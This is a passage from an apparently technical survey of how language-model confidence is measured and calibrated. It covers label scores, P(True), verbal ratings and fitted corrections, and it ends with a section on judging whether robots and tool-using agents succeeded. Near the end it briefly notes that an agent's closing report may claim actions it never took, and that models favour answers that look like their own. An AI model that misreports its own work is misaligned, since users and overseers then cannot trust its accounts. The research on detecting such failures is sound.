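Swapping the two colour words moved Mistral 7B v0.3 from near certainty in one direction to near certainty in the other. GPT-4o mini showed a similar pattern over 100 pairs of numbers. It always favoured purple when purple came first, but nearly always favoured the more numerous colour when white came first. Averaging over both orders might not fully correct this, because it is more than a constant preference for one position.

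Lovering and colleagues also compared the errors with how often each number appears in a three-trillion-token text collection. For base models on the colour problems, errors tended to be larger when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. For the GPT models, errors tended to be smaller when the frequencies differed more, with correlations from −0.40 to −0.61.

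These correlations may reflect how unequal the colour counts are, rather than how frequent the numbers are in text. Small numbers are generally more common in text, so a large difference in frequency often means that one colour heavily outnumbers the other. In that case, a model that always picks the more numerous colour has a smaller error, while a model that spreads its probability evenly has a larger one. This would produce the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. The correlations were weaker on the uniform draws, where this explanation doesn't apply.

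Newer models had the same problem. Kensho, the company behind the original study, followed up with *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), which tested several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first colour listed. OpenAI's interface returned log-likelihoods for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off, so these results don't show how well the models would do if they could work out the odds first.

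Favouring the more common colour is a sensible way to guess which marble Tommy took, but it makes the token probabilities useless as odds. A True/False prompt can have the same problem. If the claim is "Tommy's marble is red", a model that treats the question as a request for its best guess will answer "True" with near certainty whether 99 or 190 of the 197 marbles are red. A claim that includes the probability, such as "The chance that Tommy's marble is red is above 60%", has a fixed answer, but the score then measures the model's confidence in that answer, not the chance of drawing a red marble.

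## Labelling text without training: open-weight models in 2026

A bank customer's message such as "How do I locate my card?" is hard for a model to classify because several of the bank's categories might fit. Choosing the label doesn't require recalling an obscure fact, and the right label isn't random. Cook and Song's November 2026 study compares ways of measuring a model's confidence in labels like these. They chose classification because most earlier comparisons used question answering, where missing knowledge is the main source of uncertainty.

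They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read every logit. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering.

### Eleven models under the same conditions

The eleven models come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and have 1 to 32 billion parameters. None reasoned before answering. The five datasets are FEVER (three labels for whether evidence supports a claim), SST-5 (five levels of sentiment in film reviews), 20 Newsgroups (20 forum topics), Banking77 (77 kinds of customer request) and CLINC150 (151 kinds of request to a virtual assistant).

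Many of the labels are several tokens long, so Cook and Song computed a label score by adding the log-likelihoods of each label's tokens and normalising over all the labels in the dataset. For P(True), they had the model write a label, then presented that label in a second prompt as an annotator's work and asked whether it was correct. The score was the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They also drew ten replies at a temperature of 0.5 and counted how many agreed, and they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage or as one of five phrases.

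The table shows averages over nine models. It leaves out the two Llama models, which labelled only 25% and 49% of the texts correctly. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counted as 100% certain | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
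| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Verbal rating, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Label score, log-likelihoods added | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Label score, log-likelihoods averaged over deciding tokens | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Label score, letters in place of labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

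P(True) ranked labels about as well as label scoring, whose variants all had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.77, but it requires a second run of the model. Methods that use only the output text had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.66. P(True) was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.227, which was less than a fifth lower than the ECE from treating every label as certain. For Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, P(True) had an ECE of 0.187, compared with 0.199 for treating every label as certain.

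On average, none of the 30 methods in the full comparison has a better Brier score than a baseline that uses each model's accuracy on a dataset as the probability for every label. The baseline's average score would be at most 0.724 × 0.276, or 0.200, and no method averages lower than that. However, a zero-shot user wouldn't know the accuracies.

Some individual models do much better. Qwen 3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.053 and a Brier score of 0.142 when Cook and Song averaged the log-likelihoods over the deciding tokens. A token is "deciding" if the label could have continued differently at that point, as with "positive" after "very". Assigning every label the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy, would give a Brier score of up to 0.187, so the averaged log-likelihoods are clearly informative. But 0.053 is the lowest ECE among several hundred combinations of model and method, and finding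 it required the correct labels, so the ECE on new data would probably be higher. Jev, a commercial classifier that TypeSafe AI trained to give calibrated probabilities, had an ECE of 0.086 and a Brier score of 0.134 on the same datasets.

Averaging probably helps because it shrinks the differences between labels, much as a temperature above 1 does, but it can shrink them too far. When Cook and Song averaged over all of a label's tokens instead of only the deciding ones, the ECE for Qwen 3.5 9B rose to 0.328. The model was wrong about 25% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most about 0.25, and many of the scores must have been too low.

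Repeated sampling did badly here, although it was the best method on the SimpleQA questions discussed earlier. Without reasoning, ten samples give only a coarse estimate of the label score, and a temperature of 0.5 makes it coarser by squaring the odds between tokens. With two single-token labels, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.997 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.9999, so ten samples will nearly always agree in both cases.

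### Why verbal ratings were the best calibrated

On Cook and Song's verbal scale, "Very confident" counts as 80%. A model that output "Very confident" for every label and had an accuracy of 72.4% would have an ECE of only 0.076 and a Brier score of 0.206, better than nearly every method in the table, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

The actual ratings carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.636. But much of their low ECE probably comes from the numbers the researchers assigned to the phrases. If "Very confident" counted as 95%, the imaginary model's ECE would be 0.226, even though its replies would be the same.

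A five-step scale also gives many right and wrong labels the same score, and AUROC counts each such tie as half. Cook and Song say this low resolution is the most likely reason verbal ratings rank labels less well than percentages do. They advise against choosing a method on calibration alone.

### Whether discarded synonyms cause overconfidence

All the label scores so far ignore tokens that aren't labels. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) argue in *The Silent Vote* that this is a major cause of overconfidence. If a model assigns a high probability to "thrilling" but the only labels are "Joy" and "Sadness", normalising over the two labels discards the probability of "thrilling" and similar words. They call the resulting error renormalisation bias.

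Their remedy adds the probability of each of the 50 most likely tokens to the labels it resembles. A language model computes each token's logit using a vector stored for that token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A token's weight for a label is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, minus 0.8, or zero if the result is negative. The method sums the weighted probabilities for each label and normalises the sums over the labels.

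Badhe and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion, on two datasets. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, and the part of Civil Comments they used contains comments whose toxicity people disagreed about. The table shows three of the four combinations of model and dataset, with the plain normalised score first and the new method second.

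| Model and dataset | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, GoEmotions | 0.574 → 0.069 | 0.842 → 0.591 | 0.712 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Civil Comments | 0.482 → 0.108 | 0.571 → 0.517 | 0.784 → 0.882 |
| Phi-4-mini, Civil Comments | 0.395 → 0.092 | 0.542 → 0.498 | 0.812 → 0.835 |

The better AUROC suggests that the discarded tokens held useful information. The Brier scores on Civil Comments improved much less than the ECE. If that task had two labels and the Brier score adds up the squared errors for both, always answering 0.5 would give a score of 0.5.

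Scoring only "True" and "False" ignores the probability a model gives to synonyms such as "Correct" and "Incorrect". This overstates the leading label only when the synonyms favour that label less strongly than "True" and "False" do. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.05, "Correct" 0.02 and "Incorrect" 0.15. The two-way score is 0.30/0.35 = 0.86, but grouping the synonyms with the labels lowers it to 0.32/0.52 = 0.62. If "Correct" instead has 0.12 and "Incorrect" 0.02, the same six-to-one ratio as the labels, the grouped score is 0.42/0.49, which is still 0.86. Grouping can also raise the score. If "True" has 0.30, "False" 0.20, "Correct" 0.15 and "Incorrect" 0.01, the two-way score is 0.60 and the grouped score is 0.68.

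Some of the improvement in ECE may not come from synonyms. With a cut-off above 0.8, fewer tokens count towards each label, and if only the labels themselves count, the method is almost the same as plain normalisation. In a test of different settings, the ECE was 0.115 with a cut-off of 0.8 and 0.184 with a cut-off of 0.95. Even 0.184 is less than half the lowest ECE for the plain score in the table, but this comparison is rough because Badhe and colleagues don't name the dataset they used for the test.

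Similarity between the labels could explain some of it. "True" and "False" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings may be similar too. If their cosine similarity were 0.9, each would have a weight of 0.2 for itself and 0.1 for the other. A model that gave "True" 0.9 and "False" 0.1 would then get a score of 0.63, even though there are no synonyms to recover. This would improve the ECE of an overconfident model, but temperature scaling would do the same more transparently. Badhe and colleagues didn't compare their method with temperature scaling.

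Label mass tests the objection more directly, because grouping synonyms can change a two-way score by at most one minus the label mass. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports it for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 E4B on 37 datasets, using prompts that told the models to reply only with an option's code, such as a letter or "Yes". Median label mass was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and it was at least 0.93 for 99% of questions.

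Calibration was still poor. Over eight yes/no datasets, the two-way score had an ECE of 0.113 for Qwen and 0.123 for Gemma. If label mass on these datasets was typical, synonyms could have changed the average score by less than 0.05, which is too little to explain these errors. Qwen mainly erred towards "No". Its average score for "Yes" was 0.405, while "Yes" was correct 51.8% of the time.

The objection in "The Silent Vote" may well be right for small models choosing between overlapping emotions. For a True/False prompt that asks for a single word, synonyms matter only when the model gives the two labels little total probability.

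### Fake news in a different style

A model can be well calibrated on a set of texts but poorly calibrated on the same texts rewritten in a different style. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three chat models whether news articles were real or fake. The models chose between A and B, whose meanings were assigned at random for each article. On the original articles in LUN, one of the three datasets, Llama 3 8B was right 86.9% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.016.

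The researchers then used versions of the articles that a language model had rewritten, with fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or the Sun. The rewriting was meant to leave the factual claims unchanged. The table shows accuracy and ECE before and after the rewriting, averaged over the four combinations of publishers.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE |
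|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LUN | 0.87 → 0.49 | 0.016 → 0.335 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LUN | 0.89 → 0.53 | 0.070 → 0.403 |
| Mistral 7B, LUN | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.048 → 0.302 |
| Llama 3 8B, GossipCop | 0.60 → 0.37 | 0.173 → 0.451 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GossipCop | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.289 → 0.558 |
| Mistral 7B, GossipCop | 0.59 → 0.40 | 0.176 → 0.404 |

These figures use the probability of the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. The two-way score over A and B gave similar results, and the large effects differed by at most about 0.05. Confidence hardly fell when accuracy did, staying near 0.95 on rewritten LUN articles.

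With the most damaging combination of publishers, accuracy was significantly below 50% for every model and dataset. The models must have scored many of the disguised fake articles as more credible than the disguised real ones. Singh and colleagues describe the task as balanced, so a model that simply called every article fake would still be right half the time. An offset can't correct the order of the scores, and a temperature can at most make the wrong verdicts less confident.

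A second experiment changed only the tone of the articles, using the same tones for real and fake ones. Objective or neutral rewrites changed ECE by −0.026 to +0.100, while sensational or emotional rewrites raised it by 0.216 to 0.404. Singh and colleagues suggest that an alarmist tone makes every article resemble fake news. They caution that GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites, and that the sensational ones might have made the models worse at any task.

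### Repairs fitted on labelled examples

Someone with labelled cases can use them to correct the scores instead of relying on the label-free offsets described earlier. Temperature scaling fits one number, and Platt scaling fits two, a slope and an offset. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises, so it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases.

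Score A from the first section shows how this works. Its ten claims, ordered from lowest score to highest, were false, false, false, true, false, true, false, true, true, true. Wherever a true claim comes before a false one, isotonic regression pools neighbouring claims and gives each the same probability, which is the share of them that are true. The three lowest claims get a probability of 0, the middle four get 0.5 and the top three get 1. This is the best fit to the ten claims, but three examples are too few to justify calling a new claim certain. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression is more prone to this kind of overfitting than simpler methods.

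Venn-Abers prediction, which *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced, makes the uncertainty visible by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new case. Suppose a new claim scores 0.97, higher than all ten. The first fit adds it to the data as a false claim, which pools it with the three true claims below it and gives 0.75. The second fit adds it as a true claim and gives 1. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated, but the user doesn't know which. A standard formula combines them:

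p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 1 / (1 − 0.75 + 1) = 0.80

With more labelled cases the two numbers move closer together, and a wide gap warns that there is little data near that score.

*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) tested Venn-Abers prediction and temperature scaling on the "Yes" and "No" logits of Llama 2 7B on BoolQ. It used about 2,540 labelled questions for calibration and 10,156 for testing. Venn-Abers prediction had a low expected calibration error (ECE) with either spelling of the labels and hardly affected AUROC. Temperature scaling's results depended heavily on the spelling and the temperature. With one spelling, the two-way score had its lowest ECE at a temperature of about 33, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.53.

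A temperature that extreme suggests the scores were biased towards one answer, which a temperature can't correct. Giovannotti and Gammerman didn't test Platt scaling, whose offset might have fixed much of the problem with far fewer labels. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) studied a different task, judging whether models had revised code correctly, and found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression performed about equally well, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

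*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful results on P(True) itself. It tests five models on three sets of mathematics problems, with between 700 and 7,473 labelled problems for fitting. The table shows ECE for five of the 15 combinations of model and problem set.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | P(True) | After isotonic regression | After Platt scaling |
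|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.057 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.315 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM-Hard | 0.701 | 0.285 | 0.091 | 0.092 |

Platt scaling lowered ECE in all 15 combinations and isotonic regression in 14, but scores can have a low ECE after fitting and still be uninformative. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, Platt scaling multiplied the log-odds by 0.054 and added 0.46, so log-odds of 0 became a probability of 0.61 and log-odds of 5 became 0.67. Unless the original log-odds were very large, the correction worked mainly by giving every answer roughly the same probability.

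For Qwen3 4B on SVAMP, an easier set of problems, the fitted slope was negative, so a higher P(True) led to a lower corrected probability. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to stated confidence instead and got a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task. The sign of the slope is worth checking before using a fitted correction.

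### How many labels, and what happens when the data change

Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. They tested this on a different score, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, and didn't repeat the test for P(True). Harder problems needed fewer labels. If a model is right 94% of the time, 50 random examples contain about three wrong answers, which is very little evidence about how confident the model is when it is wrong.

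Sampling error limits how precisely any score can be calibrated. With 50 labels, the estimated share of true cases has a standard error of up to 0.07. That is precise enough to correct a large bias towards "True" or "False", but splitting the 50 labels into ten equal bins leaves five cases in each, with a standard error of up to 0.22. With 1,000 labels, each bin has 100 cases and a standard error of at most 0.05. As a rough guide, Platt scaling is the safer choice with fifty to a few hundred labels, and isotonic regression or Venn-Abers prediction becomes reasonable at around a thousand. Giovannotti and Gammerman leave open how many labels their method needs at minimum.

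A correction fitted to labels from a different dataset or model can make calibration worse. Ma and colleagues also tested such transfers, again with the answer-token score. Isotonic regression fitted to Llama on GSM8K lowered Llama's ECE on GSM-Hard by 0.209, but a correction fitted on GSM-Hard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Transfer between models could be worse, as a correction fitted to Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same dataset by 0.458 with isotonic regression and 0.658 with Platt scaling.

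The direction of the error can also change with the kind of question. Qwen3.8-27B gave "Yes" too little probability on ordinary yes/no questions. It gave "Yes" too much when Deußer and colleagues asked a separate yes/no question about each of many labels, such as the 28 emotions, few of which apply to any one comment. An offset fitted on the ordinary questions would raise the probability of "Yes" and so increase the error on the per-label questions.

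A tuned threshold has the same weakness. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on data similar to its training set. On a different dataset, both gave an F1 of only about 0.22, while thresholds chosen on that dataset gave 0.603. With a later version of the classifier, a temperature combined with a threshold carried over, raising F1 from 0.603 to 0.699. F1 measures decisions, not calibration, but these results show that a fitted correction may help little after the texts change. Labelling 100 cases from the new source is enough to reveal a large shift, because the standard error of their average is at most 0.05.

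## Did the attempt succeed? Robot videos and tool-using agents

A label score can also estimate whether an agent has succeeded, for example whether a robot has folded a towel or a software agent has changed a flight booking correctly. The model judges a video or transcript of the attempt. Two studies from 2026, one on robot videos and one on tool-using agents, test this without training the model for the task.

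### Two scores from one robot video

TOPReward, the robot method from the first section, uses general vision-language models with no extra training on robots. Chen and colleagues give the model the video, then the claim that the robot completes the task, and then the words "Decide whether the above statement is True or not. The answer is:". They compute one score for progress and another for success.

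The progress score is the log-likelihood of "True" alone, computed for longer and longer portions of the video. If the robot is getting closer to its goal, the score should rise. Chen and colleagues measured how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. On 497 videos of successful attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.942. GVL, an earlier method that shuffles the frames and has the model write a completion value for each, averaged 0.316 with the same model. On another collection of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with written values (0.572) than with the log-likelihood (0.430).

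The progress score depends on which task the prompt names, but it is not a success probability. In 150 videos of successful attempts, the log-likelihood of "True" averaged −1.68 when the prompt named the right task and −5.04 when it named a different one. A log-likelihood of −1.68 corresponds to a probability of only 0.19, even though all of these attempts succeeded. The remaining probability may be on "False" or on tokens that are neither label. The prompt never mentions "False", so a model could just as naturally continue with "not".

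This doesn't matter for measuring progress, which depends only on changes within a video. Chen and colleagues also used these changes to train a robot by imitation. They gave each step of a demonstration a weight of exp(0.2 × the rise in log-likelihood), capped at 2, so a rise of 3 gives a weight of 1.82 and a fall of 3 gives 0.55. Over six tasks with ten trials each, the robot scored 40.7 out of 60, counting partial successes, compared with 28.7 when trained on the same demonstrations without weights.

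The success score must be comparable between videos and has two parts. The first is the rise in the True-False log-odds d, which is the average over the last three portions of the video minus the average over the first three. The second is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" as the answer to a second prompt, about whether the complete video shows the robot completing the task. Chen and colleagues standardise each part over all the test videos, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then add the two.

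Using the rise in d removes any constant bias toward "True" or "False" that the scene causes. The start of the video serves as a baseline, much like the empty input in contextual calibration. But using the rise can rank videos differently than the final score does. If d rises from −4 to 1 in one video and from −1 to 3 in another, the first has the larger rise but the lower final two-way score (0.73 versus 0.95).

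The combined score isn't a probability either. A score of 0 means that a video is typical of its set, whether 5% or 95% of the attempts in that set succeeded, and the same video would get a different score in another set. A robot deciding whether to retry after a single attempt can't use this score without reference videos.

### The test on 279 attempts

Chen and colleagues tested the success score on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts from one robot platform. They compared it with GVL and with Robometer-4B, a detector trained on robot data.

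| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.728 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.930 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.965 |

With this many videos, each of the three higher figures has a standard error between 0.01 and 0.02. The smaller Qwen model is therefore not detectably better than Robometer, but the larger one probably is better. Matching a trained detector without training is impressive, but AUROC measures only discrimination, and Chen and colleagues report no measure of calibration. Robometer predicts a success probability, and *Robometer* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if that probability is at least 0.5. TOPReward's success score has no such natural threshold.

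The method also used some information about outcomes, because Chen and colleagues chose the answer word by comparing each token's average probability at the end of successful and failed attempts. "True" had the largest gap. Choosing one word is a tiny amount of fitting, but it requires labelled attempts. The comparison also favours high-probability tokens. A drop from 0.40 to 0.20 is a larger gap than a drop from 0.02 to 0.0001, although the second drop is much larger in log-likelihood.

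Chat formatting made the results much worse. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the prompt in the markers of a chat conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B's average progress measure fell from 0.945 to 0.500, and that of Molmo2-8B, another open model, from 0.652 to 0.523. On videos of a two-armed robot, Qwen's fell from 0.947 to 0.269. Google's interface requires chat formatting, which may partly explain Gemini's weak result.

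A likely reason is that "True" is the natural next token after "The answer is:", but a chat model starting a new reply might begin with "The statement" or "Based on the video". The probability of "True" then depends on how the model tends to start its replies as well as on whether the robot succeeded. Normalising over "True" and "False" might have helped, but this experiment used only the probability of "True".

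The problem may not be limited to one format. *ARS* (2026) describes another team's attempt to use TOPReward. The method gave reasonable results with the same two Qwen3-VL models but not with the newer Qwen3.6-27B. With the newer model, the progress measure was 0.452, even after the team tried other prompt formats and switched reasoning on and off. The team suspected prompt formatting but did not isolate the cause.

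Some failures are also hard to see. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success. On assembly tasks where success depended on parts making contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60 (chance is 0.50). These results are for verdicts, but they also matter for label scores. An offset could correct a general bias towards success, but if the video doesn't show whether a plug is fully in its socket, the best score a model can give is close to the share of such attempts that succeed.

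Training the judge on robot attempts helps mainly with familiar robots. Josef Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 attempts and computed a success probability from two tokens, with a calibration step. Its AUROC was 0.993 on 268 new attempts by the same model of robot, but 0.890 on 459 attempts from labs and robots absent from the training data. Before this training, the model had an AUROC of 0.900 on those 459 attempts, so the training did not improve its ranking of them.

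### Software agents that judge their own transcripts

Software agents leave a transcript of messages and tool calls. In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether P(True) works on such transcripts in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. Five models each attempted 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions over several turns, and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The customer-service tasks involve an airline (50), a telecom company (114) and a shop (114). In these tasks, a language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow company policy while it looks up and changes records.

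Each model then read its own transcript, up to its last action, along with the policy and the list of tools. The instructions were to act as a "binary evaluator" and reply with only TRUE or FALSE. They defined success strictly, so partial completion, a wrong argument in a tool call or a skipped confirmation counted as failure.

Bouchard and Chauhan define the score as the probability of the TRUE token and don't describe normalising it over the two labels. They also don't report the total probability on the two labels, so probability on other tokens, such as "True" in ordinary spelling, may have lowered some scores.

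Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, the ECE and the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 / 0.24 / 54% | 0.40 / 0.29 / 24% | 0.85 / 0.10 / 11% | 0.71 / 0.25 / 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 / 0.26 / 5% | 0.55 / 0.49 / 52% | 0.61 / 0.25 / 25% | 0.59 / 0.38 / 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 / 0.23 / 26% | 0.23 / 0.55 / 20% | 0.61 / 0.12 / 11% | 0.67 / 0.25 / 16% |
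| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.15 / 65% | 0.36 / 0.45 / 74% | 0.66 / 0.43 / 80% | 0.62 / 0.23 / 68% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.85 / 0.18 / 49% | 0.66 / 0.56 / 74% | 0.73 / 0.51 / 61% | 0.66 / 0.32 / 55% |

On BFCL-v4, the scores rank attempts about as well as P(True) ranks short answers, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85. On the airline tasks, the AUROCs range from 0.23 to 0.66, and three of the five are below chance (0.5). Expected calibration error (ECE) ranges from 0.10 to 0.56 and averages 0.31.

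The airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks. In four of the five cases, the rarer outcome occurred at most 13 times. MiniMax-M3's AUROC of 0.66 has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.87, so it might be no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B's 0.23 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so this model probably did tend to give higher scores to its failures than to its successes.

Long conversations fail more often, so Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked attempts by number of turns, with the shortest first. On the airline tasks, this simple baseline had AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.78 and beat P(True) for all five models. It also beat P(True) for three models on the telecom tasks and one on the shop tasks. Turn counts are therefore a useful comparison to make before using P(True) on transcripts.

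The scores were also wrong in different directions for Qwen2.5-7B and MiniMax-M3, so an offset that helped one would hurt the other. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on only 20% of the airline tasks, so scores that were too low can account for at most 0.20 of its ECE of 0.55, and at least 0.35 must come from overconfidence. MiniMax-M3 succeeded on 74% of the same tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.26 of its ECE of 0.56, and at least 0.30 must come from scores that were too low.

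Leaving out the normalisation could have lowered MiniMax-M3's scores, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. The model's stated confidence, which doesn't depend on label mass, had an ECE of 0.48 on the same tasks, and by the same reasoning at least 0.22 of that must come from values that were too low. The strict definition of success in both prompts may have led the stronger models to rate their own attempts too low.

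### Stated confidence and repeated runs

To measure stated confidence, Bouchard and Chauhan had each model guess "Yes" or "No" and write the probability that its guess was right. The average ECE over the 20 combinations of model and dataset was 0.32, almost the same as for P(True). On the airline tasks, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than P(True) for every model except MiniMax-M3, but the samples are too small for this to be strong evidence.

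They also ran each task three more times at temperature 0.7 and measured how well the new runs agreed with the original. One measure compares the sets of tools the agent used. Another has a Gemini model read two transcripts and decide whether they led to the same outcome. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for stated confidence and 0.36 for P(True). On the airline tasks, the best agreement measure beat the better of P(True) and stated confidence for all five models, but the difference was clearly larger than the noise only for Qwen3.5-9B.

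Used directly as a probability, agreement on the outcome had an average ECE of 0.23, better than 0.31 but still poor. An agent can fail in the same way every time. In the customer-service tasks, two successful runs led to the same outcome 95% of the time, but two failed runs did so 40% of the time. GPT-4o mini failed 89% of the telecom tasks, where agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of only 0.34, compared with 0.85 for P(True).

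Repeating the task also takes much more work than reading the transcript one extra time. In a simulation the agent can cancel the same booking four times, but repeating a real customer's request would require a copy of the company's systems and someone to play the customer.

### Why a transcript is harder to judge than an answer

Bouchard and Chauhan have to withhold the exact success criteria from the judge, because a deployed agent wouldn't have them either. For the airline tasks, software replays the agent's tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and counts the attempt as a success only if the result exactly matches the database that the correct actions would produce. The judge has to infer from the conversation what the customer wanted. If the customer never mentioned a preference that the grading depends on, two identical-looking transcripts could have different outcomes, and the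 best score would be between 0 and 1, as with the census records.

The grading adds some noise. The simulated customer may cause a failure by giving wrong or incomplete information, and for 40 of the shop tasks another language model decides part of the grade. The transcripts also contain shortened tool outputs, so a detail that would expose a mistake may be missing.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each of 12 steps right with a probability of 0.97, and any mistake is fatal, it succeeds only 69% of the time. To catch a failure, the judge has to find one wrong argument to a tool call in a long record that is otherwise fine, which is harder than spotting a mistake in a short trivia answer.

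One alternative is to estimate the uncertainty of each step and combine the estimates. Custers and Aslansefat (2026) did this for a group of agents that build insurance models in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*. They first convert each agent's average log-likelihood into a probability with a function fitted on earlier runs. In one example, most steps had a probability of around 80%, and the whole workflow had a probability of 55%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the workflow's average probability was also 55%, but nine of ten runs succeeded. Ten runs are very few, but combining steps this way may well be too pessimistic, since a later step can repair an earlier mistake.

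Bouchard and Chauhan tried simpler ways of combining the token probabilities of an agent's actions, and the results depended heavily on which one they used. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each action over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23. P(True) avoids this choice because it uses the answer to one question about the whole transcript.

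A third difficulty is that some of the evidence comes from the agent itself. An agent that writes "I have cancelled your booking" may have cancelled the wrong booking or none at all. Bouchard and Chauhan note that an agent's closing message is often only its own report of the actions that matter. The tool calls are better evidence, but a judge has to check them against the message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models also give an answer a higher P(True) when it appears to be their own, which could make the problem worse. However, if models simply accepted such reports as true, their scores would be too high everywhere, and MiniMax-M3's were too low.

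### Predicting success before the attempt

All of these scores describe finished attempts. They can help decide whether to repeat a task or pass it to a person, but they come too late to prevent a harmful action. A prediction made before the attempt can help decide whether to start. Like the early number in *CALIBER*, this prediction should match the share of such attempts that succeed.

*VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability that a robot's current attempt will succeed, given the camera images and joint positions so far. It learns a score from successful demonstrations and converts that score into a probability with Platt scaling, rather than comparing the log-likelihoods of label words such as "True" and "False".

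Most work on predicting success in advance uses stated confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models state their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying, and all of them overestimated their success rate. The models had to answer without reasoning first, because a reasoning model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning before stating a number. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) also uses a written number, from 0 to 100, and tells the model not to start solving the problem. A label score read at the first token would keep the model from solving the task before predicting, since it could not write out any work first.

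Other work trains a separate output, as with P(IK). *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains linear classifiers on a model's internal activations before it writes anything to predict whether it will solve mathematics and programming problems.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that plays a simplified version of Minecraft. A language model chooses subgoals such as "collect wood", and a small, fast network carries them out. Before each choice, the system estimates the chance that the network will achieve each subgoal from the current position. The prompt for this estimate describes the scene and ends with "Your success rate is:", so it looks at first as if the system might read a label score.

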